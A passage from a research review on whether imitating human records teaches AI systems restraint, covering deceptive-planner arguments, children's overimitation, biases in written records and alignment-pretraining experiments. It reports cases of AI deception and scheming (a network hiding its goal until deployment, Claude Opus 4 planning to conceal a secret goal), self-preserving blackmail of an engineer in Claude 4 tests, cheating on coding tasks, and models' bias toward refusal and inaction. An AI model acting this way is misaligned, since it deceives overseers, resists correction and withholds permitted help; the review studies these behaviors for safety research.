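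4. Once people put the network to use, it stops imitating and pursues the goal.

A deceptive network would fit the training data as well as an honest imitator, so the data alone couldn't rule it out. Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 paper took its examples from reinforcement learning and claimed only that deception might happen, not that it was likely.

#### Would the planner know it was in training?

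Cohen and Hutter first argue that step 2 would not arise naturally. Training keeps whatever helps the network predict the next human action. A planner can do this while treating each calculation as its whole world, with nothing before or after. Even if it knew that the network would continue to exist, no fact of physics would establish that the later network was "itself" and worth protecting.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides some relevant evidence, although it did not set out to test this argument. It compared how confidently models predict the next word when reading their own answers and when reading other models' answers to the same questions. Large finished models were more confident on their own text, as if they recognized it. The base model showed almost no difference, which fits Cohen and Hutter's picture of a network with no awareness of its own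 part in events.

In the OLMo checkpoints, however, recognition of the model's own output appeared with supervised fine-tuning, though only when the text was in the Assistant's position. Preference tuning extended it to other positions, and RL strengthened it. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as behavioral cloning, so even imitation can make a model somewhat sensitive to its own output if the training concentrates on a single character.

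Believing that training will change one's goals requires much more than recognizing one's own text. The training data for base models includes a great deal about how developers train neural networks, so the facts about training are easily available. But pure imitation doesn't obviously give a hidden planner a reason to apply those facts to itself. The first reply therefore seems strong for a base model and weaker for an assistant that developers have taught to think of itself as an AI in training.

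#### Would training leave the planner alone?

The second reply concerns step 3. To pass as an imitator, the network needs some part that works out what a person would do. During training, the planner's only useful contribution is to approve that part's answer every time, which Cohen and Hutter say requires no planning. Training should therefore replace the planner with a fixed "yes" and use its parameters for something more helpful, such as spotting exceptions to the usual human behavior.

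The planner might share parameters with the part that imitates people. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that has learned to identify both the subject of a picture and the artist on a recording. If training continues on pictures alone, the network's ability to recognize recording artists fades. They concede that the argument isn't conclusive, partly because it depends on how the network is built.

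Even if the planner outputs "yes" to everything in training, its conditions for outputting "no" may persist for a long time. Training changes a parameter according to how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss, and a small change to those conditions may not affect any prediction. In that case, the loss would not directly change them. They would disappear only as training reused the parameters for something else or as a separate penalty shrank them, and either could take a long time.

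Experiments on emergent misalignment give a rough idea of how well an unused habit can survive. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, at least on their tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a harder test, in which GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior. Misaligned answers almost vanished on the standard questions, but when the prompt resembled the original coding task, the model still gave substantially misaligned answers to two of the eight questions.

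Further training on good behavior had weakened the habit, as Cohen and Hutter would expect, but had not removed it. Nobody claims that this model contained a planner protecting itself, and the researchers had deliberately trained the bad behavior into it. Pure imitation of ordinary people has no comparable step for introducing a deceptive planner. The two replies therefore give better reason to think that imitation wouldn't create such a planner than that it would remove one. If a planner formed in some other way, for instance during RL, later training on good human examples might only teach it when to hide.

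## What children's copying shows about how norms are passed on

Children also learn much of their conduct by copying, and they can copy an action without knowing the reason for it. Since 2005 psychologists have studied this by showing children how to do something and including steps that visibly achieve nothing. Children tend to copy those steps as well, which researchers call overimitation. This copying passes on a rule only if the child concludes that people ought to include the extra steps. The child may instead believe that the steps work, or want to be like the adult.

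### Useless steps on a transparent box

*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) compared 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda with 16 children at Scottish nurseries, whose average age was four years and one month. An adult removed a bolt from the top of a box and poked a metal rod into the hole beneath it, where the rod hit a barrier. The adult then opened a door at the front and used the rod to pull out a reward.

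One version of the box was opaque, so the learner couldn't tell whether poking the top was useful. The other was clear, so the barrier was visible. Each animal or child tried both versions. The table gives the median share of rod insertions that went into the useless top hole.

| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
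| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees dropped the useless step once they could see it was useless, and those that began with the clear box mostly left it out afterwards too. The children copied it throughout, even though the experimenter left the room and said they could do whatever they thought necessary. She did this because children in a pilot study had told her they thought the game was about copying her.

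The samples were small, and both species watched a human, which may have made the demonstration matter more to the children. But Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues (2019) review 54 studies in *‘Over-imitation’* and cite later work on apes with consistent results.

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried much harder to stop children from copying. They trained 63 children aged three to five to spot unnecessary actions. For example, the experimenter tapped a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised children who said the feather was silly. He then opened an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again with a useless step, and left the room. Depending on the object, the odds of performing the useless step were 5 to 147 times as high for these children as for children who had not watched him. Those who had done best in training copied just as much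 as the others.

The experimenter then pretended that the study was over and asked the children to check quickly whether his assistant had put the toys back. On two of the three objects, they copied the useless step about as often as before. On the third, they copied it less often, but still four times as often as children who had seen no demonstration. In another experiment, he warned 29 other children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them not to copy it. The warning had no statistically significant effect, though with only about 15 children per object, the test could have missed a moderate one.

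The children copied selectively. One object had a basket that the adult needlessly turned by an awkward handle, and 78% of the children who copied the turn found an easier way to turn it.

### Belief, affiliation or norm

The same copying can have different causes. Lyons and colleagues favored the explanation that children are mistaken about cause and effect. They argued that children automatically assume that whatever an adult deliberately does to a tool is necessary, and can't easily override this assumption. The assumption usually makes sense, because children can't see how most of the tools around them work.

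In the experiment that gave their best evidence, the adult performed the useless step on one half of an object and took a toy out of the other half. Children often copied the step when a connector joined the halves. When nothing joined them, the step couldn't affect the toy, and children did not perform it significantly more often than those who had never watched the adult. Children who copied just to be sociable should have copied the step in both cases.

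But mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) tested 94 children aged five to eight with simple, familiar objects and found that the older ones copied useless actions more. According to Hoehl and colleagues, the children who copied an action in that study were also more likely to call it silly afterwards, so they presumably didn't think it did anything.

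Children copy useless steps partly because they want to affiliate with the adult. Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which children watched two adults open a container, one with useless steps and one without. One of the adults then left, and children included the useless steps only if the adult who had performed them stayed. But people also copy strangers who aren't teaching them anything. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had an actor posing as a visitor open it. Most of the children and most of the adults who watched copied every useless step, and none of them knew they were in an experiment.

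*The role of context in “overimitation”* adds another possibility, that people who see no outside purpose in a movement take the movement itself to be the goal. None of these explanations requires the child to think that anyone else should do the same.

### Objecting when somebody else breaks the rule

Psychologists can't tell from copying alone whether children have learned a norm, so they began to watch how children react when someone else acts differently. A child who wrongly believes that a step is necessary has no reason to complain once she sees someone succeed without it, and a child who only wants to be like the adult has no obvious reason to care what a third person does.

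Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught three-year-olds an invented game called "daxing", in which players rolled a colored block like a die to decide when they could put blocks into holes in a wall. A puppet called Max then built with the blocks, after announcing either that he was going to dax or that he would rather build. The children protested significantly more when he had said he was going to dax, often in words like "No! It does not go like this!" Two-year-olds showed the same pattern in a simpler version of the game, though they gave orders rather than mentioning how the game should go. Dislike of building, or surprise at seeing it, wouldn't explain why the protests depended on what Max had said he would do.

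In 2012 Kenward found that children also criticize someone for leaving out a pointless step. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate*, tested this with 95 children, about half aged three and half aged five. An adult performed a pointless action on one object, then used a separate object to ring a bell or produce some other effect. For half the children, she gave the whole sequence a made-up name, such as "daxing". For the others, she described only the result, "ringing the bells". A puppet then played twice, once with the pointless action and once without it.

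The children protested in 29% of the trials in which the puppet left the action out, and hardly ever when it was included. About half of them protested at least once. They protested more when the sequence had its own name, and some still protested after the puppet had rung the bell, which showed that the missing action wasn't needed. When asked, the five-year-olds tended to say that leaving it out was incorrect, while the three-year-olds' answers were no better than chance.

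This is good evidence that copying can pass on a rule to some children, and that a child can infer a rule from very little, since the adult never said that everybody had to perform the pointless action. But although nearly all the children copied the action, they let most omissions pass without clear protest. Some may have been too shy to protest, but copying was clearly much more common than enforcing.

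Critics question how much the protests show. In *Young children's protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) examine what Rakoczy and colleagues' method can and can't reveal about early normative understanding. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* distinguishes the rules that define a game from the norms of social life, which people constantly negotiate. Someone who moves a rook diagonally isn't playing chess, but someone who lies to a supplier is still negotiating. A child who objects to bad daxing may understand that it breaks the rules of the game without understanding why lying is wrong.

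### Replications and differences between cultures

The finding that children copy useless steps has replicated well. Useless steps make a demonstration longer and harder to remember, so Speidel and colleagues (2021) built a box on which a sequence with useless steps was no longer than one in which every step was necessary. Children aged two and a half to five still copied the useless steps, and older preschoolers copied more than younger ones whether or not the sequence included useless steps.

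Overimitation, the copying of useless actions, isn't equally strong everywhere. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills*, a review, describes several studies in which San children in southern Africa overimitated as often as preschoolers in Brisbane. In another study, Aka children, also hunter-gatherers, overimitated much less than the children of Ngandu farmers and less than Aka adults, although every group performed the useless actions more often than not.

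The evidence on why children copy is less consistent. Hoehl and colleagues point out that when other researchers told children an experiment was over, the children switched to the efficient method, unlike those in the 2007 study. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* reports that three- to six-year-olds copied a useless action as often after watching two people perform it together as after an individual demonstration. If copying depends on norms, one might expect more copying after the joint demonstration, because joint action looks more like a shared practice.

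Hoehl and colleagues conclude that causal reasoning and social motives both contribute, in proportions that depend on the situation. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, suggest how the two combine. Five- and six-year-olds watched one adult tear up another's picture and a third comfort the victim with a new picture. Either the offender or the helper then showed the children how to get a marble out of a transparent box, including some useless steps. The children copied these steps to the same degree whichever adult showed them. When the other adult then demonstrated the efficient method, copying fell in both groups. If the offender had shown the useless steps, copying fell to the level of children who had seen no demonstration, but it stayed above that level if the helper had shown them.

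On this account, children first copy without asking why, and choose whom to follow once they realize that there is a choice.

### Which parts of this carry over to AI

Suppose all the buyers at the manufacturer email a colleague in finance before accepting a quote above $50,000, and no messages explain why. The rule exists to prevent fraud, but to an agent that cares only about price, the email would seem as unnecessary as the bolt on top of the box. An efficient learner would skip it, as the chimpanzees skipped the useless step, while a behavioral clone would send it because the buyers did.

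Children and AI trained to imitate people both copy safeguards without knowing the reasons for them, at least at first. This is the best case for the analogy between them. Many human safeguards look pointless to someone who doesn't know their history, and a learner that copies them anyway is safer than one that keeps only what it can justify.

But the useless steps in these experiments take a child only a few seconds, while restraint often means giving up something valuable. Hoehl and colleagues mention one study in which children had more to lose, though still far less than someone who turns down money or power. The children raced an orangutan puppet to get a reward out of a box, and kept performing the useless steps even though this made them lose repeatedly. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that the children may have expected the orangutan to follow the same rule.

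A learned norm is also not necessarily a good one. Children enforced the rules of daxing, which an experimenter had made up, and they initially copied someone who had just been cruel. If all the buyers invented rival quotes, a newcomer could learn that this is how to buy and complain when a colleague was honest.

Byrnes thinks the analogy fails at a deeper level. In *Foom & Doom 2* he argues that a human brain has no direct way to turn an observation into an action. Seeing someone wave involves predicting sights and sounds, while waving involves sending commands to one's own arm. People therefore imitate only when something makes them want to, consciously or not, a desire he traces to the brain's reward signals. Someone may try skateboarding after seeing a person they admire take it up, but they become less likely to try it if they despise the skateboarder. A base model needs no such motive,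 because pre-training directly turns the observation that the next letter is "a" into a tendency to output "a".

Byrnes's other example is a man called Ahmed, who stands in a queue and gets ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that queuing leads to ice cream, and will queue if that is the best way to get some. Most people also learn something about how they ought to behave, because they want to fit in. Byrnes thinks an AI that learned only by RL would be like the first observer, and would treat human norms as facts about other people.

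The picture-tearing experiment fits the skateboarding example only partly, because the children's dislike of the offender, if they felt any, didn't affect their copying until they saw another way to open the box. Byrnes allows for unconscious motives, so he could say the children wanted the marble and assumed the adult knew how to get it. This makes his claim hard to test on children. His description of pre-training is better supported, because it follows from how the training works.

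A base model doesn't have to like people or want their approval to copy their decency, so the copying can't fail for lack of a motive. But it also learns from people whom a child might learn to avoid, so developers have to choose which behavior it copies, for instance when they select dialogues for fine-tuning. A child who wants to do things properly also has a reason to keep doing so when a shortcut appears. Pre-training may give a model a similar desire, since Byrnes thinks it picks up human desires along with human behavior, but copying alone doesn't show that the model has one.

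### A protest test for a language model

The puppet experiments suggest a way to test whether a model has acquired a norm. Asking it whether an omission is wrong wouldn't be enough, because its training text is full of such judgments. The rule about emailing finance would also make a poor test, because the text contains plenty of complaints about skipped approvals. Rakoczy and colleagues avoided a similar problem by inventing a game that no child had played.

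A researcher could do the same with the buyers:

1. Write a set of logs in which every buyer adds a meaningless tag to the subject line of large orders. Leave out any message that explains the tag or complains about a missing one.
2. Fine-tune a base model on these logs.
3. Give it a thread in which a buyer places a large order without the tag and the goods arrive safely. Let the model write the next message as a colleague whom nobody has asked for an opinion.
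4. Repeat this with a thread in which the buyer used the tag, and with one in which the buyer left it out after announcing that the order was only a software test.

Suppose the model objected in 30 of 100 threads where a real order lacked the tag, and in 2 of 100 in each of the other cases. The model couldn't have learned this difference by copying complaints about the tag, because there were none. It would have inferred from behavior alone that the tag was a rule and that it applied to real orders, roughly as the three-year-olds did with daxing.

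Nobody appears to have run this experiment. The coin-flip test also went beyond the Assistant's own lines, but it involved harmful tasks that safety training already covers rather than a new rule.

Even a clear result would not show whether the model had adopted the rule or had only learned that office workers object when people break one. The researcher could check by giving the model a reason to skip the tag, such as by telling it that tagged orders take a week longer, and seeing whether it still tagged its own orders. A model might scold a colleague for leaving out the tag and then leave it out itself, as people sometimes do.

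## How much restraint the record of human behavior contains

An imitator can copy only the restraint that appears in its training data. Those data overrepresent people who write a lot, people whom others write about, and people in jobs that developers want to automate. If people reach these positions by bending rules, a model that copies them will learn more rule-bending than one that copies a random sample. Even if most people are honest, the record can be full of dishonest ones, because people write about some kinds of behavior much more readily than others.

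### Do ruthless people gain more power?

In *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) followed students from American universities into their working lives. In the first of two studies, 457 people filled in a personality questionnaire as undergraduates or business students between 1999 and 2008. In 2018, an average of 14 years later, they reported how much influence they had at work, whether they could reward or punish subordinates, and how high they ranked.

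Disagreeable people tend to be quarrelsome, cold and selfish, and to manipulate others for their own gain. In the study, these traits did little to help them gain power. A student who was one standard deviation more disagreeable than average ended up 0.045 standard deviations higher on the power scale, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. That would move an employee from the 50th percentile of power to about the 52nd. Being one standard deviation more extraverted would move the same employee to about the 60th.

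The second study followed 214 other people and collected ratings of them from 540 of their coworkers. The figure for disagreeableness was 0.020, and extraversion again predicted power. The 95% interval in the larger study ran from −0.04 to 0.14, so disagreeable people may have a modest advantage, but a large one is unlikely.

The coworkers' ratings suggest an explanation. Employees who intimidated others had somewhat more power (a correlation of 0.21), but so did those who were generous and cared about others (0.36). Disagreeable people were more intimidating and less generous, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Political behavior, such as building alliances with influential people, had the strongest correlation with power (0.49). Anderson and colleagues don't use the term to mean anything underhanded. A model that copied people who got ahead would therefore learn a good deal of maneuvering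 for influence, along with helpfulness and competence.

In the purchasing example, 20 of 1,000 buyers mislead suppliers. If the firm promotes buyers without regard to honesty, about 2% of its senior buyers will be dishonest too, and a clone of the senior buyers will mislead suppliers about as often as a clone of all the buyers. If dishonest buyers were three times as likely to be promoted, about 6% of the senior buyers would be dishonest. The results for disagreeableness look more like the first case.

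But disagreeableness isn't the same as breaking rules, and an embezzler might score as highly agreeable. The participants had also attended selective universities and were about 38 years old on average, so few of them can have reached the very top. The larger study left out anyone working in an organization with fewer than five employees, which excludes many people starting a business, and founders may well be different. The economists Ross Levine and Yona Rubinstein found that Americans who went on to run their own incorporated businesses tended, as teenagers, to score higher on aptitude tests and engage in more illicit activity than other people. This doesn't show that breaking rules made the businesses succeed, since a taste for risk could explain both.

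Politics may also be different. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings don't directly cover electoral politics, though he expected disagreeable politicians to have trouble keeping the alliances they need.

### What people do with power once they have it

Someone may gain power by being helpful and then behave badly once they have it. Anderson and colleagues cite earlier research in which having power made people more disagreeable, and suggest that this is one reason so many powerful people seem nasty. They leave open whether nastiness helps people keep power.

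Their data give a little evidence against a strong effect of this kind. They measured personality again in 2018, and disagreeableness was still unrelated to power. If power had made these employees much nastier, the more powerful ones should have scored higher. But most of them had bosses, colleagues and personnel departments to answer to.

Rulers with few checks on them come closer to the situation that worries AI researchers. George Washington gave up the American presidency after two terms, although no law required it. Xi Jinping, by contrast, began a third term as China's president in 2023, after the legislature removed the two-term limit. Such cases can't show how an ordinary person would behave with the same power, because people who become rulers are far from a random sample. But language models are trained on accounts of people who gave up great power as well as people who held on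 to it.

### What gets written down

When a buyer could have taken a bribe but didn't, the record usually shows only an ordinary order at an ordinary price, with no sign of the opportunity. An AI that imitates people may therefore be trained on many examples of honest behavior and still learn little about what people do when they could gain from dishonesty.

News coverage has the opposite bias, because wrongdoing is unusual and therefore interesting. Suppose one business deal in 1,000 is fraudulent, and newspapers report one fraud in ten but only one honest deal in 10,000. A million deals then produce about 100 stories about fraud and 100 about honest dealing. A reader who took the newspapers as a fair sample would conclude that half of all deals are fraudulent.

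People who cheat successfully try to leave no record of it. Suppose 15 of the manufacturer's 20 dishonest buyers invent their rival quotes over the phone. The email logs then show only five dishonest buyers, and a clone trained on the logs bluffs 0.5% of the time instead of 2%. The clone is more honest than the buyers it copied, but only because the logs miss most of their bluffing. If the firm later lets the clone make phone calls, it will have no examples from the logs of how buyers behave on the phone.

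People also tend to describe their own motives flatteringly. A buyer who told the truth because he feared getting caught may write in a memoir that lying would have been beneath him. A model can learn from such accounts how a principled person talks without learning how often people act on their principles.

These distortions may not cancel out, but a good predictor can partly correct for them by learning which kind of text it is reading. It can predict fraud in a newspaper's business pages and honesty in a routine email to a supplier, as an experienced reader would. This works as long as the data contain plenty of firsthand records of the kind of person or machine the model has to imitate. There are many such records of human buyers, but until a few years ago there were hardly any of AI assistants, and most writing about intelligent machines was fiction or speculation.

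### Continuing the story of a rogue AI

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought in which it told itself to be careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the thought with "making paperclips" and then planned how to keep the goal hidden. An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in discussions of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal. The model more likely supplied the kind of secret that AIs have in stories.

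Cohen and Hutter discuss a more alarming version, which they call the Character Destiny Argument:

1. An imitator trained on human text comes to believe that its own recent words belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI.
2. It continues the story in the way it expects such stories to go.
3. In the story, the AI takes control of humanity and causes its extinction, so the imitator does the same.

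They find the argument implicit in a 2022 piece by the writer Gwern Branwen, who thought the scenario was plausible enough to discuss but not likely.

Cohen and Hutter first reply that the imitator has no reason to believe step 1. People on Earth wrote its training data, and a good predictor will give more weight to this true explanation unless somebody deliberately starts a story about a superintelligence. People have done this with ChaosGPT, an AI agent set up to play a destructive AI. For such cases, Cohen and Hutter's second reply is that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an imitator of them wouldn't either. Someone who typed such a story into a computer with an internet connection would not take over the world, even if the computer carried out the character's actions.

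The second reply is convincing about extinction, at least for an imitator that knows no more than the people it imitates, but it doesn't cover lesser crimes. A novelist can easily write a blackmail letter that would work on a real person, so an AI agent that continued a story about blackmail could do real harm if it had access to an email account.

The first reply also weakens once developers turn the model into an assistant. An AI is producing the assistant's words, and the prompt often identifies the assistant as an AI. The model can then predict how an AI would behave without misjudging its situation, and its prediction will depend partly on the descriptions of AIs in its training data.

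In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Their safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with almost no examples of an AI using tools on its own. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) think the models treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what they had learned about AIs in pre-training, most likely from science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits their explanation, although they didn't trace the behavior to particular stories.

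### Adding good and bad AIs to the training text

Changing the record and training again directly tests its effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on about 550 billion tokens. One version was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained after a filter had removed text about AI, which made up about 9% of the pre-training data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total and showed AIs in high-stakes situations, behaving badly for one version and well for the other. These documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film summaries.

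The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and asked it to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one, it had to design its successor and could make the successor faithful to its developers' goals or secretly to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of scenarios, but none were written for the second set. The last column gives results on the first set after standard post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

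| Training text | First set | Second set | First set, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

A model guessing between two options would choose the bad action half the time, so the ordinary model was only slightly better than guessing. The documents about good AIs made a large difference, which carried over to scenarios the documents hadn't covered. When Tice and colleagues saved the documents about bad AIs for the end of training, the base model chose the bad action 67% to 74% of the time in the first set.

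The model that saw documents about bad AIs throughout its training behaved better after post-training than the one that saw ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behavior may be easier to train away from it. But models that saw these documents only late in training still behaved worse than the one trained on ordinary text.

Adding good examples also worked much better than removing text about AI. In many of the added documents, an AI considers a harmful action, explains why it is wrong and chooses something else. Ordinary records of human life mostly leave out moments like this, when someone notices a temptation and resists it. A model that has read nothing about AIs in such situations has learned neither to seize power nor to decline it.

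The experiment was limited because Tice and colleagues used small models and trained only one of each kind. The models also only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than resisting a temptation that comes up in the middle of a long task. In a separate test, stories about kind AIs, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, helped far less than documents about the high-stakes situations in the questions, such as an AI designing its successor.

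### Does the effect last in larger models?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to repeat this with a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. During midtraining, a stage after pre-training, OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good AIs, another on the same number about bad AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training, including RL on mathematics and code, but no safety training.

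On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In conversations, the copies trained on good and bad AIs behaved about equally well, and on some tests both did substantially better than the third. When the model acted as an agent, for example on impossible coding tasks that tested whether it would cheat, there was no significant difference on average. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may simply have made safety issues more noticeable to the model, and that they may also have made it better at recognizing a test.

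Kutasov and colleagues got much better results by training models on different documents, which combined text about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow with stories about AIs that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through further RL.

The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's further RL rewarded harmless behavior, so it encouraged the same behavior as the documents. OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. The documents also differed. Many of Anthropic's stories described what a character was thinking and why it made its choice, and some were about ordinary difficult conversations.

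Another Anthropic experiment suggests that the reasons given for restraint mattered. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a temptation similar to those in the tests and didn't give in. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed the ethics of its choice, misconduct fell to about 3%. A set of conversations in which the assistant advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma worked about as well as a set of temptation examples 28 times its size.

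In the earlier example, four people walked past a bank without robbing it, each for a different reason, and a log of their movements would not show those reasons. These results suggest that this ambiguity matters in practice. A model trained only on the right action may learn little from it, while one also trained on a good explanation can behave well in situations the examples never covered. Human writing contains many such explanations, although the assistant's reasoning behind these results was better and more consistent than most of what people write.

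### Changing what the model reads about people

The documents in these experiments were mostly about AIs, but stories about people can have a similar effect. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on 6,000 stories about human characters, some helpful and some dismissive. The Assistant took on traits from the characters it resembled. Even when characters showed their dislike only through body language, it could learn to express a negative choice in words. Elite characters influenced it more than other characters did, passing on habits in one experiment and moral beliefs in another.

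If this holds more generally, the conduct of successful people matters out of proportion to their number. An AI purchasing agent presumably resembles a skilled buyer more than a gardener, so it may copy the buyer's scruples, or lack of them, rather than the gardener's. In that case, it is fairly good news that nasty people succeed no more often than nice ones.

Training on documents about bad behavior can also affect how a model treats people. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of a model on documents that differed mainly in whether they described chatbot users as wanting to help others or exploit them. The copies then played trust games, in which a player sends money to a partner and hopes to get some back. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users expected less in return and sent less. It also scored higher on tests for narcissism, psychopathy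 and manipulativeness. Its beliefs about people shifted even when such documents made up 1% of the training tokens.

Training a model on news that overreports fraud could do some harm even if the model never imitates a fraudster. An AI purchasing agent that expects suppliers to cheat might withhold information from them or decide that bluffing is fair.

### When a few examples reveal a different motive

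In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied how easily later training can override what a model has learned from reading. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a charter that shares out work fairly and never mentions cost, and another on text about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then trained both models on 8,192 example assignments in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples didn't show which principle the clerks were following.

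When the principles later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The texts about clerks had determined which principle each model followed, since the examples did not. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk broke the charter to save money. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time.

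After the change, the model also followed the charter less and less as the extra cost of doing so rose, as though breaking it merely carried a penalty. Before the change, it had kept following the charter even as that became more expensive, much as if the charter were a side constraint. In conversation, both versions knew the charter and endorsed it about equally, so an interviewer who only asked about their principles would have missed the difference.

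The purchasing logs differ from the trading experiment, even though the share of buyers who mislead suppliers is also 2%. In the trading experiment, the 164 examples were the only ones that distinguished fairness from thrift, and all of them favored thrift. In the purchasing logs, 98% of the buyers who could have gained by lying told the truth. Baines and colleagues also tried a mixture in which 10% of the examples favored the charter and 10% favored profit, and each model's original motive weakened.

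A model can be trained on millions of words about fair dealing and thousands of honest transactions and still learn its motive from a few cases in which being honest meant giving something up. What it learns from people will depend heavily on what they did in such cases, which human records cover least.

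## How language models compare with people in moral judgment and rule-keeping

Ordinary records seldom show what people do when honesty is against their interest, but psychologists can create such situations in a laboratory, give a language model the same task, and compare its answers with the participants'. Some of these studies compare judgment, meaning what people and models say is right, while others compare conduct, meaning what they do when cheating would benefit them. A model could match people well on one and badly on the other. Nearly all the models in these studies had also gone through post-training, so a difference from people doesn't show that imitation failed.

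### A bias toward doing nothing

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the responses of 285 Americans to 22 dilemmas with those of four chat models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, as when a household decides whether to save water in a drought.

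People tend to judge harm they cause by acting more harshly than the same harm caused by doing nothing. Psychologists call this omission bias, and the models showed it more strongly. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures for questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job you hate that does a lot of good. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

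The models also leaned toward answering "no". On everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, reversing the question shifted people's verdicts by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' verdicts by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

A bias toward inaction, called omission bias, leads to the same behavior as restraint only when the harm would come from acting. Suppose a purchasing agent learns that a supplier uses forced labor. An agent with a strong omission bias won't place a new order with that supplier, but it won't cancel an existing order either.

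Larger models may have less of this bias toward inaction. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a deer is badly injured. In the first version, a friend is waiting to be told to put it down, and in the second, he will do so unless someone stops him. A model that answers "no" both times, refusing to give the order and then to stop him, favors inaction over a consistent view on whether to put the deer down. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did this in 49% of the dilemmas and the 70-billion-parameter version in 11%. Two other model families showed the same trend.

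Lee and colleagues had selected dilemmas likely to bring out the bias. The average across eight models was 30% on those dilemmas and 17% on a random sample of all the dilemmas they had written. They tested no people, so their results don't show whether the larger models were still more biased than humans. The results do suggest that the gap Cheung and colleagues measured in 2025 may have shrunk.

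### How closely models agree with people

Studies of other dilemmas disagree about how closely models' judgments match people's. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* asked 52 models whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Proprietary models, and open models with more than 10 billion parameters, came fairly close to human judgments. Their answers favored people over animals and more lives over fewer. But updating a model didn't reliably bring its judgments closer to people's. *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) found that GPT's answers differed markedly from human participants' on dilemmas such as the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several.

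Differences in how the questions were presented may explain some of this disagreement. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers could change when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

Answers from people and models may not be comparable even when the questions are worded identically. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the exact questions that earlier human participants had answered. Occasionally a model replied that an AI has no moral preferences, and the researchers then told it to pick one of the options. The resulting answer may be weak evidence of what the model would do if it were free to decline.

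Models have agreed with people more consistently about whether a rule has been broken. Most rules have both a text and a purpose, and the two can conflict. If a rule bans shoes indoors to keep the floor clean, someone in brand-new shoes breaks its text but not its purpose, while someone with muddy bare feet does the reverse. Experiments show that people consider both. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that Almeida and colleagues repeated some of these experiments with language models in 2024 and found that the models' answers correlated very highly with people's. Other research found that models were about as good as people at telling an outright violation from the use of a loophole.

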